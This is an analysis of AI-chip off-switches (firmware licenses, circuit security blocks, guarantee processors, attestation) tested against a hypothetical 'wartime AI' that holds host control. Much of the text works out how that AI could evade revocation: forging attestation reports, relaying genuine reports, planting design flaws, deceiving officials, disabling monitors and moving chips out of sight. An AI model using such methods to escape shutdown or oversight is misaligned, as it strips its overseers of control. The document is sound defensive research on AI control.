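In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a serious flaw in the firmware of servers, not of AI chips, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The flaw is in EDK II, open-source code on which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware. It is a memory error, a mistake that lets an attacker's data overwrite memory it should not reach, in the part that lets a server load its operating system over the network. The two companies traced the mistake to April 2008. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

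To use the flaw, an attacker needs no password but has to reach the server over the network during the short time it is starting up this way. The attacker can always crash the server, but running code on it also requires knowing exactly which firmware it has. Jesse Michael of the security company Eclypsium said that attackers would have to adapt the code to each model, version and configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*. Google's researchers ran code on a test machine in their laboratory, and the machine started an operating system that had no valid signature, even though Secure Boot was still switched on.

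Servers that start from their own drives are not at risk, according to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость*. Intel told reporters it had found no affected models among the products it still supports, and Arm said the flaw did not concern its products. The attacker's code disappears when the server restarts, but it can first install something that lasts longer.

How the models found the flaw matters more here than what it does. Google's team found it in May with a system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws and tests whether an attacker could reach them before an engineer looks at them. An unreleased research model at Anthropic found the flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, which the company's researchers verified. After researchers disclosed nine flaws in the same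 networking code in January 2024, several projects looked for more by feeding such code malformed data, but evidently missed this one.

The models had two advantages that an AI attacking a chip license might lack. EDK II's source code is public, whereas the wartime AI would normally have only compiled firmware. The networking package had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, while a chipmaker would presumably maintain its license check. Even so, the flaw remained for 18 years in code that much of the industry relied on. Long use is therefore poor evidence that firmware has no serious flaws left, and a new license check would lack even that evidence.

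The flaw has been slow to fix. The researchers had planned to keep it secret until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare. In September 2026 the firmware company AMI published a proposed fix that revealed the flaw, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. TianoCore added the fix to EDK II on October 15 and publicly warned of the flaw a week later. Firmware companies then had to add the fix to their own products, and server makers had to adapt those products to each model before operators could install it. By early December, HPE and Supermicro had released updates for several models, while progress at other companies varied, according to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*. Operators still waiting for an update can limit starting servers over the network and isolate the networks used for it.

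TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warned that securing most servers could take months and that the published fix would help criminals work out the attack. Fixes to the same code, EDK II, have been slow before. In 2023 the security company Binarly complained in *A Fractured Ecosystem* that a less serious flaw remained unfixed more than 400 days after Binarly had reported it.

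A fix for an AI chip should reach the operator faster, since one chipmaker writes the firmware and could send the update directly. But if the AI can find and exploit a flaw within days, a fix that takes even a few weeks would come too late.

### A limiter that failed and a processor that held

Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards offers some guide to how long a check like this might last. The company introduced the limit in 2021. Within weeks of the first limited card going on sale, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The driver came from Nvidia itself, so no attacker had to break a signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

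Petrie thinks a license check would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the limiter had to tell mining apart from other work, while a license check only has to turn the whole chip on or off. That removes one source of mistakes, but a chipmaker could still accidentally release signed firmware with the check switched off for testing. An AI that installs the fleet's updates could then put that firmware on every chip before the chipmaker noticed.

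Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor in the iPhone that protects its most sensitive data, is a more encouraging example. Rohlf, who is otherwise skeptical of chip controls, accepted in 2024 that it had largely withstood attacks in recent years. CNAS had cited it for the same reason. But Rohlf thought the comparison was limited, because an adversary trying to evade export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on breaking into an iPhone.

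A license check added to existing firmware would at first resemble the limiter more than the Secure Enclave. It would be built quickly, added to a product designed for something else, and partly dependent on the chipmaker never approving a bad release. A chipmaker could bring it closer to the Secure Enclave by giving it a small processor of its own that runs nothing else and accepts very few kinds of input. But that would require new chips, and the main attraction of a firmware license is that it can be added to existing ones.

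### Attacks that also touch the hardware

Petrie concedes that without changes to the hardware, his design is open to physical attack. For example, someone who tampers with the right signal wires might stop the meter from recording use accurately. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered firmware licenses on current chips very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, regard them as quick to deploy but open to tampering by well-resourced groups.

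Physical access could also help the wartime AI find a flaw in the software. If a technician extracted the firmware's code or secrets from just one chip, the AI could then look for a mistake to exploit on the others.

By 2025, Petrie was describing the firmware version as a near-term measure, because a sophisticated physical attack might need to defeat only one point in it. He proposed building thousands of separate checks into the circuits of each new chip instead.

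## Would an off-switch built into the circuits hold?

An administrator can replace a chip's firmware or leave an old version running, but no command from the host can rewire a circuit. If the license check were part of the wiring, the wartime AI could no longer choose which version of the check the chips run. But any mistake in the wiring would last for the life of the chip.

### How the blocks work

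Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of its address.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero, so it doesn't perform its operation. It generates its own nonce with a random-number circuit of about 70 transistors and requests a license through the host. If the license that comes back is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working until it receives another valid license.

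The AI could reuse an old license only if a block produced the same nonce again. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, and he puts the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10⁻²⁵. Searching the chip for the signing key wouldn't help either, because the main version of the block holds only the authority's public key.

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built such circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie allows just under 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks, that comes to

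10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers the allowance tight, because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist physical attacks. But some of that circuitry protects secret keys, and Petrie's main block has none. Even if each block needed 200,000 transistors, 10,000 of them would make up only 2.5% of the chip.

### What redundancy protects against

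A defender usually has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the operation it controls. Suppose an attacker has a method that defeats any given block 99% of the time, and that each block succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks on a chip is then

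0.99¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

This reasoning works well for physical attacks. A technician using a focused ion beam to edit the circuits would have to make thousands of edits per chip, on features smaller than most ion-beam machines can resolve, and any slip might ruin the chip. An AI that depends on hired technicians would probably have to give up on this method.

Adding more blocks protects much less against design mistakes, because identical blocks all contain the same mistakes. Suppose the signature circuit wrongly accepts one kind of malformed signature. The AI could send a license with that kind of signature to every block on every chip, and the whole fleet would keep running. If there is a 1% chance that the design has such a flaw and the AI can find it, the government has about a 1% chance of losing control of the fleet, whether each chip has ten blocks or 10,000.

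Some physical disturbances also reach every block at once. A brief change in voltage can make a circuit skip a check. Petrie expects such glitches to be too unreliable to work on thousands of separate circuits, but the blocks on a chip may share a power supply. Software can also cause glitches without anyone touching the chip. Ansari cites Plundervolt, an attack published in 2019, as an example of how hard it is to secure a protected area inside a processor. Software with administrator rights lowered the voltage of some Intel processors until calculations inside the protected area went wrong, which could reveal secret keys. Intel fixed this with an update that blocks software from using that voltage control.

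An AI with host privilege might try something similar if the host can set the chip's voltage. Petrie suggests having each block run its check at a random time and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch. The chipmaker could also build in voltage limits that the host can't override.

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. One kind would replace the random nonce with a permanent count of used licenses, which would take about 2,000 bits of memory for five years of daily licenses. Another would replace public-key signatures with a secret key that the block shares with the authority, in case quantum computers become able to forge today's signatures. A third would use no cryptography. Each license would have to contain part of a long secret stored in the block, so this kind would get weaker with use. After five years,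 an eavesdropper might know half the secret.

If a chip had five kinds of block, each with a 10% chance of a flaw that the AI could find, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all five would fail would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the flaws would probably be related, because all five might use the same counter for the allowance or the same circuit for withholding the operation, and the same engineers might design them with the same software. A mistake in a shared part would defeat all five. Separate teams working from scratch would reduce this risk, but nobody has measured by how much for circuits like these. Two of Petrie's alternatives, unlike his main design, also put secrets on the chip that an attacker could steal.

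### Paths that no block guards

The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ also assumes that a single working block can stop the whole chip. Whether one block can do so depends on where the blocks are. An AI chip does its arithmetic in many similar units, and some chips can work with a few faulty units switched off. Suppose a chip has 100 units with 100 blocks each, and each block guards only its own unit. A method that defeats 99% of blocks would free 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the units, and the AI could send all its work to those.

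The remedy is to put many blocks on parts that every computation must use, such as the routes to memory. If 1,000 blocks guarded those parts, the chance of defeating all of them on a given chip would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The AI could then expect to free fewer than one of its 10,000 chips.

Petrie recognizes that attackers might rewrite their workloads to use only pathways without blocks. He recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path for computing or moving data. The wartime AI would be well placed to look for a gap, since it decides what work the chips do and can try many variations. The audit would also be much harder than checking a block. A block has 40,000 transistors, but to show that nothing gets around the blocks, auditors would have to examine the rest of the chip, including any test modes its engineers left in.

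Having so many blocks also makes accidental failures a bigger problem. Each block needs its own license, so renewing the whole fleet would take 100 million licenses. If one license in 100,000 failed by mistake, nearly 10% of the chips would have at least one stopped block after every renewal. The authority could resend the licenses that failed. But the chipmaker might be tempted to let chips keep running with a few stopped blocks. If it did, the AI would have fewer blocks to defeat.

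### A guarded processor with rules that can change

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, FlexHEG, which uses one larger processor instead of thousands of blocks. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor, so besides checking licenses, it could, for example, limit the computing used to train a model, or halt training if the model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous abilities.

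If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system erases the secrets on both chips. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses. That would stop the AI from using the chip, but the government wouldn't get a working chip back.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on sale with the top rating under an American standard for tamper-resistant enclosures. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than most devices because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. They suggest strict repair procedures so that nobody can pass off tampering as maintenance. In the wartime case, those procedures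 would have to cover work orders that the AI writes.

The rules in a guarantee processor are software, so authorized parties can change them as AI develops. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless it receives an update every three months or so. Petrie and Aarne add that each license could specify the oldest software version it will work with. This would partly solve a problem with firmware licenses, which is that the AI could keep a flawed version running indefinitely. It wouldn't help if the AI found the flaw before an update fixed it and used it to disable the update requirement too.

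The guarantee processor is also more likely to have flaws than a block, which reads one short message in a fixed format. The processor has to run general programs, interpret descriptions of the chip's work, and keep up with network traffic of 800 gigabits a second or more. Petrie and Aarne would ideally make it fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. The wartime AI would produce much of the data that the processor reads, so it could look for mistakes in how the processor handles that data, and each update might introduce new mistakes.

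One proposed safeguard for chip owners would be a serious weakness in the wartime case. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggested in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) that every chip could revert to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This was meant to reassure owners who fear ever stricter rules. Petrie and Aarne later pointed out that if this fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. Even without a flaw, the AI could switch to the fallback when renewals stopped and keep running in smaller groups of chips, so a government that wants to be able to revoke its chips' licenses can't allow the fallback.

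Ansari favors the enclosed processor for international agreements because one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that the single enclosure creates a single point of failure. That preference makes sense when the opponent is a state with laboratories. The wartime AI has poor access to laboratories but excellent access to software, so the blocks would probably be the better choice against it.

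### Can any device withstand a much better hacker?

Security engineers disagree about whether people can build a device that keeps out an attacker far more skilled than they are. One view is that skill helps only if the attacker can control something. If a device runs from memory that nobody can rewrite and accepts messages in only one format, even a brilliant attacker may have no way to break in.

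The opposing view is that useful devices rarely stay so simple. A device that has to recognize dangerous behavior by an AI must read the AI's output and be updated as AI systems change, and both requirements give an attacker something to control. A skilled attacker may also find physical effects, such as Rowhammer, that the designers left out of their model.

Petrie's blocks are close to the simple device in the first argument, and the guarantee processor is closer to the complicated one in the second. Engineers can check a small fixed circuit exhaustively with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit follows its specification for every possible input. They can't test every input individually, because a signature is usually hundreds of bits long. Formal verification is practical for a small block, and Nvidia appears to have done it for the security logic on some of its chips'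 control processors, according to Petrie and Aarne. It would be far harder for a whole AI chip, or for a guarantee processor whose software keeps changing.

A proof can't show that the specification is right, that the transistors behave normally when the voltage drops, or that the factory built the circuit as drawn. A much better hacker would concentrate on these gaps, but the block itself has few of them, and most would take physical access or inside help to exploit. If the designers do their work well, the AI would probably find it easier to look for an unguarded path elsewhere on the chip than to break the block.

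The block can be this simple only because the licensing authority decides whether the AI should keep running. The AI might deceive the officials who make that decision, and a better block would do nothing to protect them.

### If an AI helped to design the chip

Petrie and Ansari both discuss sabotage by people and states during design or manufacture, but an AI that wrote part of the chip's design could do the same. It might leave one pathway without a block, or make the random-number circuit slightly predictable so that nonces eventually repeat. Either could pass for an ordinary mistake. The wartime AI could exploit the flaw even if a different model had planted it, as long as it knew about the flaw or could find it.

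Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. This is a good way to catch changes made at the factory. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But photographs can't reveal a flaw in the design itself, because every chip would match the design, so someone has to find that flaw by understanding the design.

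Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems write the software that checks claims about a chip's work, and using at least as much computing to have other AI systems review it. More review should catch more honest mistakes. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, or had similar training, they may all miss the same flaw, just as identical blocks all share the same flaw. The reviewers might also leave a flaw in place deliberately.

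For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying versions from three manufacturers and having them vote, so that one compromised version could not decide the result alone. For the blocks, a simpler precaution is to keep the AI that the government may later want to stop, and any close relatives of it, out of both design and review. A human team could design a 40,000-transistor block without them. But if chipmakers come to rely on AI for the rest of the chip, where an unguarded path would be, doing without it there would be much harder.

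### How long new chips would take

Petrie analyzes possible attacks on his proposed off-switch but doesn't report building or testing a block. In April 2026 Ansari described hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart caution that chip licenses able to resist adversaries may be difficult to design. FlexHEG is slightly further along. In 2024 its designers reported work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements.

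Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. After launch, the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chipmakers started in January 2027, the older chips would drop out of that work between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has, and slower growth would lengthen the transition.

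A government that wanted off-switches only in its own 10,000 chips could buy chips from the first production run, perhaps within one to four years if a chipmaker agreed to build them. Most other AI chips would still have no off-switch then, and the AI might be able to move to those.

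## Could the AI forge proof of what the chips are running?

A license check inside a chip confirms only that the authority signed the license. To decide whether to sign, the authority may first ask the hardware for a remote attestation report. A report can help the AI only if renewal depends on the report's contents. If the government has already decided to take back all 10,000 chips, the authority stops signing regardless of what the report contains.

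Suppose the wartime government renews the licenses each week as long as the reports show approved firmware on the chips and a monitoring program supervising the AI. An AI that had removed the monitor would lose its licenses if it reported truthfully, but would keep getting renewals if it lied, until someone noticed. Or suppose the government revokes the licenses for 8,000 chips after the war and leaves 2,000 running for hospitals. The AI could keep using those 2,000 by passing itself off as hospital software.

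The AI might forge a report, or pass along a genuine report from another machine. It might also send a genuine report about approved software that later does something the government never approved.

### How an H100 identifies itself

Nvidia's H100 produces its reports as part of a feature called confidential computing. This feature turns the chip into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the host is not supposed to read or change. Cloud customers use it to keep their data private from the company that runs the servers. It works with a similar feature on the server's main processor, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The main processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts. Even the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, shouldn't be able to read that memory.

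*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, traces how the H100 builds its report.

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
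2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks that Nvidia signed the first piece of firmware. The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short number that would almost certainly come out different if anyone had changed the firmware at all.
3. The chip mixes its fused secret with these measurements to produce an attestation key, so different firmware would give it a different key. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
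4. On request, the chip fills in 64 records with measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier, meaning whoever checks the report, follows a chain of five certificates:

   attestation key → chip identity → provisioner → chip model → Nvidia's root certificate

It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
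6. The verifier compares the measurements with a signed list of the values Nvidia expects. If any of them differs, the chip fails verification.

The verifier normally runs in the customer's virtual machine, on the same server as the chip. A licensing authority would have to run the verifier on its own computers, because an AI that administers the server could change a "fail" to a "pass."

Nvidia publishes little about how this works inside the chip, so Gu and colleagues inferred much of it from outside. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed software, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They tested a single H100 at a time, attached to virtual machines on a server with AMD processors. In one experiment, they read about 4.2 million addresses through which a host normally controls the chip. With confidential computing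 on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what each one does.

They also found that the host could see some of the bookkeeping for commands sent to the chip, although the commands themselves were encrypted. A hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing this bookkeeping. The researchers did not forge a report, but this is only weak evidence that nobody could, because they were studying data transfers and could not inspect the closed firmware.

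Their study left out attacks that open the chip to probe its wiring and attacks that only stop the system from working. The second omission matters little for licensing, since an AI that blocked its own reports would lose its license renewals.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips work in much the same way and can also encrypt the links between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much these protections slow down a server with eight B200s. Running language models was about 1% to 3% slower with a good configuration, and training on all eight chips was 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and assumed the security works. If their figures hold elsewhere, the slowdown would not be much of an obstacle for a government that wanted attested chips.

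The chip's report covers firmware and settings, but it doesn't identify the AI model or other program the chip is running. For that, the authority needs a second report, from the main processor, with a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. Researchers have managed to forge this second report, which is the only one that would show whether the monitor was there in the wartime example.

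### Forgeries that needed only software

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that made an AMD processor sign false reports of the software it was running. The attack worked every time. It requires control of the hypervisor and the server's UEFI boot firmware, but no physical access. AMD designed SEV-SNP, its protection for virtual machines, to withstand an attacker with that control. The reports come from a small security processor inside the main one. This security processor failed to check that the boot firmware had locked certain settings. An attacker could use this flaw to replace the hash of the software in a virtual machine, and the security processor would then sign the false hash with its real key.

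The researchers tested only a processor from AMD's latest generation, Zen 5, because they had no suitable board for older ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes for that generation's servers and for three older server series. AMD released all four fixes between November 26 and December 15, 2025, and disclosed the flaw in April 2026. It rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10. Such ratings are lower when the attacker must already be an administrator, but that requirement would not stop the wartime AI, which is already one.

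That AI would probably have all the access Fabricked needs, since it manages the virtual machines and installs updates through the management controllers. It could also leave AMD's fix uninstalled. But AMD's reports include the firmware version, so the authority can refuse any report from a version without the fix. The government could also buy server boards that accept only boot firmware signed by their manufacturer. Schlüter and colleagues note that such boards exist, though the one they used accepted altered firmware.

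On one older generation of AMD processors, an attacker can forge the version number too. AMD tries to prevent this by giving each firmware version its own secret, from which the processor derives its signing key. In simplified form, the secrets follow the rule

secret for version *n* − 1 = hash(secret for version *n*).

A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version 10 can therefore compute the secret for version 9 but not for version 11, so an attacker who takes over old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as new firmware. The chain starts from a root secret in the processor's fuses, and anyone who has that secret can compute all the others.

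Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from an AMD Milan processor. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. Their attack, BadFuse, requires administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite its stored firmware, for example through the management controller, and the wartime AI would have both.

BadFuse depends on a flaw in code built permanently into the processor. AMD disclosed that flaw in 2021, and when Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD replied that it believed no action was necessary because the flaw had already been disclosed. The earlier disclosure doesn't help an authority decide whether to believe a report from a Milan processor. AMD can't rewrite the permanent code in processors it has already sold, so the authority's safest policy would be to refuse all reports from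 Milan processors.

More such flaws are likely. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way for a malicious hypervisor to trick AMD's security processor.

### Forgeries that needed a technician

In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarize TEE.fail, an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules to record the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but theirs, built with secondhand equipment, cost less than $1,000.

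Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers used these repetitions to recover a secret key that Intel servers use to sign their reports, even though the server they attacked was fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report about any software on any machine, even one with no protection.

A technician's visit to one server might therefore let the AI forge reports for the entire fleet. The authority could limit this because the stolen key belongs to one processor. If it recorded the identity of every processor before the handover and accepted reports from each one about only a single server, the AI could use the key to forge reports for only eight of the 10,000 chips, assuming eight per server. Chuang and colleagues similarly suggest accepting only listed processors in places known to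 be physically secure.

Intel and AMD do not regard this as a flaw they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of Xeon server processors and says such physical attacks remain outside the scope of Intel's protections. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change the memory encryption on its current processors.

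In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a smaller interposer that someone can install in minutes. The parts for each one cost $159 when they are built in batches of ten. TEE.fail only records data, but DDRop discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data as though it were new. The encryption doesn't reveal this because it can't check whether the data is current.

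On a server with Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the server produced a valid report with the false measurement. DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated the forged report on Intel. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that TEE.fail had to slow the server's memory, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. That makes it harder to notice. An optional, stronger TDX setting blocks some of the team's other results, but not the forgery. A complete fix would need memory encryption that can recognize old data, which probably means new processors.

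DDRop doesn't steal a key, so the AI would need an interposer in every server whose report it wanted to forge. For 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, the parts would cost about $200,000. If each installation took ten minutes, one technician could finish in about 26 eight-hour shifts, and the AI could describe the work as routine memory replacement. This would be far easier than editing the circuits of 10,000 chips, but it would leave an unfamiliar circuit board in every server that an inspector could find.

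The table includes one more result from the TEE.fail team, in which they reused a genuine Nvidia report.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Hardware | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (Schlüter and colleagues) | Control of the hypervisor and boot firmware | AMD processor signs a false software measurement | Tested on Zen 5; AMD lists fixes for four server series | Install AMD's firmware fixes and refuse reports from older versions |
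| BadFuse (Shen and Qin) | Administrator control of the host and its stored firmware | Valid reports for any firmware version | AMD Milan | No fix from AMD; refuse reports from Milan processors |
| TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues) | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Stolen Intel key that can sign any report | Intel servers with DDR5 memory; on AMD Zen 5, theft of keys from a virtual machine | No fix for current processors; guard the servers and accept only listed processors |
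| Reused Nvidia report (Chuang and colleagues) | The stolen Intel key and a genuine Nvidia report from another computer | Unprotected work passes Nvidia's check | Intel TDX with Nvidia confidential computing | Tie the two reports to the same machine |
| DDRop (De Meulemeester and colleagues) | One brief visit, $159 in parts, then control of the host | Intel server issues a valid report with a false measurement | Intel TDX; also affects AMD SEV-SNP | No simple patch; guard and inspect the servers |

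Most of these attacks require someone to physically handle a server, which would at least slow the wartime AI and give people a chance to notice. But Fabricked and BadFuse need only the access the government gave the AI. An authority that relies on the main processor's report should therefore require current firmware, exclude Milan processors, and expect to learn of more flaws after it has issued some licenses.

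### A genuine report from the wrong machine

The reused Nvidia report was a relay attack, in which an attacker presents a genuine machine's response to the verifier as coming from another machine. Chuang and colleagues tested it on dstack, a set of tools from Phala Network for running programs in Intel's confidential virtual machines. They presented a report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying their attack "also breaks GPU attestation." The attack defeated the check without forging Nvidia's signature.

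A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the AI can forward it to the genuine machine and send back the answer. A long delay might reveal a relay from another city, but a relay from the next rack would probably add too little delay to notice.

How much a relay would help the AI depends on the license's terms. In Petrie's design, each firmware license is for one chip. If the AI relayed a report from chip B while trying to renew chip A's license, the authority would issue a license for chip B, which chip A would reject.

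A relay is more useful when renewal depends on two reports. The AI could send chip A's genuine firmware report with a genuine report from another server that is running the approved monitor. Chip A would then get a license while attached to a server with no monitor. If the authority didn't track which processor belonged to which chips, the AI could use reports from a few monitored servers to renew the licenses of chips in all the others.

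The remedy is to tie the reports together. The virtual machine and the chip already agree on a shared secret when they connect. Each could include a hash of that secret in its signed report, and the authority could reject any pair whose hashes didn't match. This would stop the AI from combining genuine reports from separate machines, but an AI that could forge the main processor's report could still include the matching hash in the forgery.

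### How far a flaw in the main processor reaches

The confidential virtual machine handles data before it goes to the chip, and it can configure the chip. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the chip's protection. An attacker who can forge the main processor's report can do similar damage by putting a different program in charge of the chip. The authority would then be wrong about what the chip was doing, even though the chip was genuine, its firmware was approved, and its report was accurate.

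However, none of these attacks extracted the identity key from an Nvidia chip or made one misreport its own firmware. The authority could still learn from the chip whether the licensing firmware was installed. With suitable firmware, the chip could also confirm that it would reject older versions and had used up its earlier licenses. A firmware license depends on these facts, and the AI could not have used Fabricked to falsify them.

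An off-switch built into the circuits is even less vulnerable to forged reports, because each block needs a valid license whatever a report contains. But a forged report could still lead the authority to issue that license.

It is harder to judge whether an AI could forge Nvidia's own reports. The H100 produces them on small processors that run signed firmware, as AMD's security processor does. AMD has published source code for some of its firmware, which helped the Fabricked team find the flaw. Nvidia's firmware is closed, so the lack of a published forgery may only mean that fewer people have been able to look for one.

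### When the approved software is the AI

The wartime AI may not need to forge anything. The government chose this AI and approved its software, so an accurate report would show exactly what the authority expected. Attestation can show which model a machine loaded but not what that model will do, because the hash of the AI's weights is the same whether it follows orders or decides to keep the chips.

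The measurement also describes the software only as it was at launch. Schlüter and colleagues waited until a virtual machine had passed attestation, then switched on a debugging mode that let the host read and alter the virtual machine's memory. Each attempt had an even chance of working, and over 1,006 trials the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine could not detect it. An AI running as approved software could change what it was doing without such a flaw, by writing and running new programs or by following a plan it had saved in its notes.

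The authority could require every server to restart from the approved software before each renewal. That would remove any programs the AI had added since the last restart, unless it had saved copies elsewhere. But the servers would then run the same AI again, with the same tendencies.

Adding a monitor to the approved software would help more, because the main processor's report would show that the monitor was there at launch. The monitor would then have to resist tampering by the AI until the next restart, so it would be safer in a separate virtual machine that the AI couldn't administer. The kind of guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose would have an advantage because it could check the chip's work while the chip was running.

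### What the protection hides from the operators

Confidential computing also makes the AI harder to supervise. Asad and Grunseid describe its purpose as letting an operator run a workload without being able to read or alter it. Nvidia disables some of its performance tools in this mode because they could leak protected data. This is useful for a hospital that rents chips from a cloud company. But in the wartime case, the AI is the workload, and the operators who aren't supposed to be able to read or alter it include the people who are supposed to watch it.

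If the AI controls the confidential virtual machine, even staff with full access to the server might be unable to read what the AI is computing. They could still measure how much power the chips draw, since Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing doesn't change it, and they might learn something from the timing of commands. But neither would reveal whether the AI was planning supply routes or looking for a flaw in the license check.

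The government can avoid much of this by making the approved software send human staff a record of the AI's work, and by refusing to license any server whose report shows it running different software. The record would have to come from a part of the system that the AI couldn't edit. The government would also need to set this up before the handover, because once the AI is running, staff may be unable to add it without the AI's cooperation.

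This protection wouldn't keep the AI running if someone turned off the power. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a system stays available, and Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can shut the workload down at any time. In the wartime case the AI controls the host, so staff would need a switch that doesn't depend on the host, such as a circuit breaker.

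## Could it hide where the chips are?

To cut the power to 10,000 chips, staff have to know which buildings the chips are in. The government would know this at the start of the war. But the AI writes the work orders and keeps the inventory, so it could have servers moved a few at a time and leave the records unchanged. The government would need a way to locate its chips without relying on the AI's records.

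The leading proposal is delay-based location verification. It uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce with its secret identity key, the host passes the reply back, and the landmark checks the signature and stops the timer. Because a signal takes time to travel, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

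distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 km a second through optical fiber. If a request and the chip's signed reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, even if the chip spent that time computing its signature.

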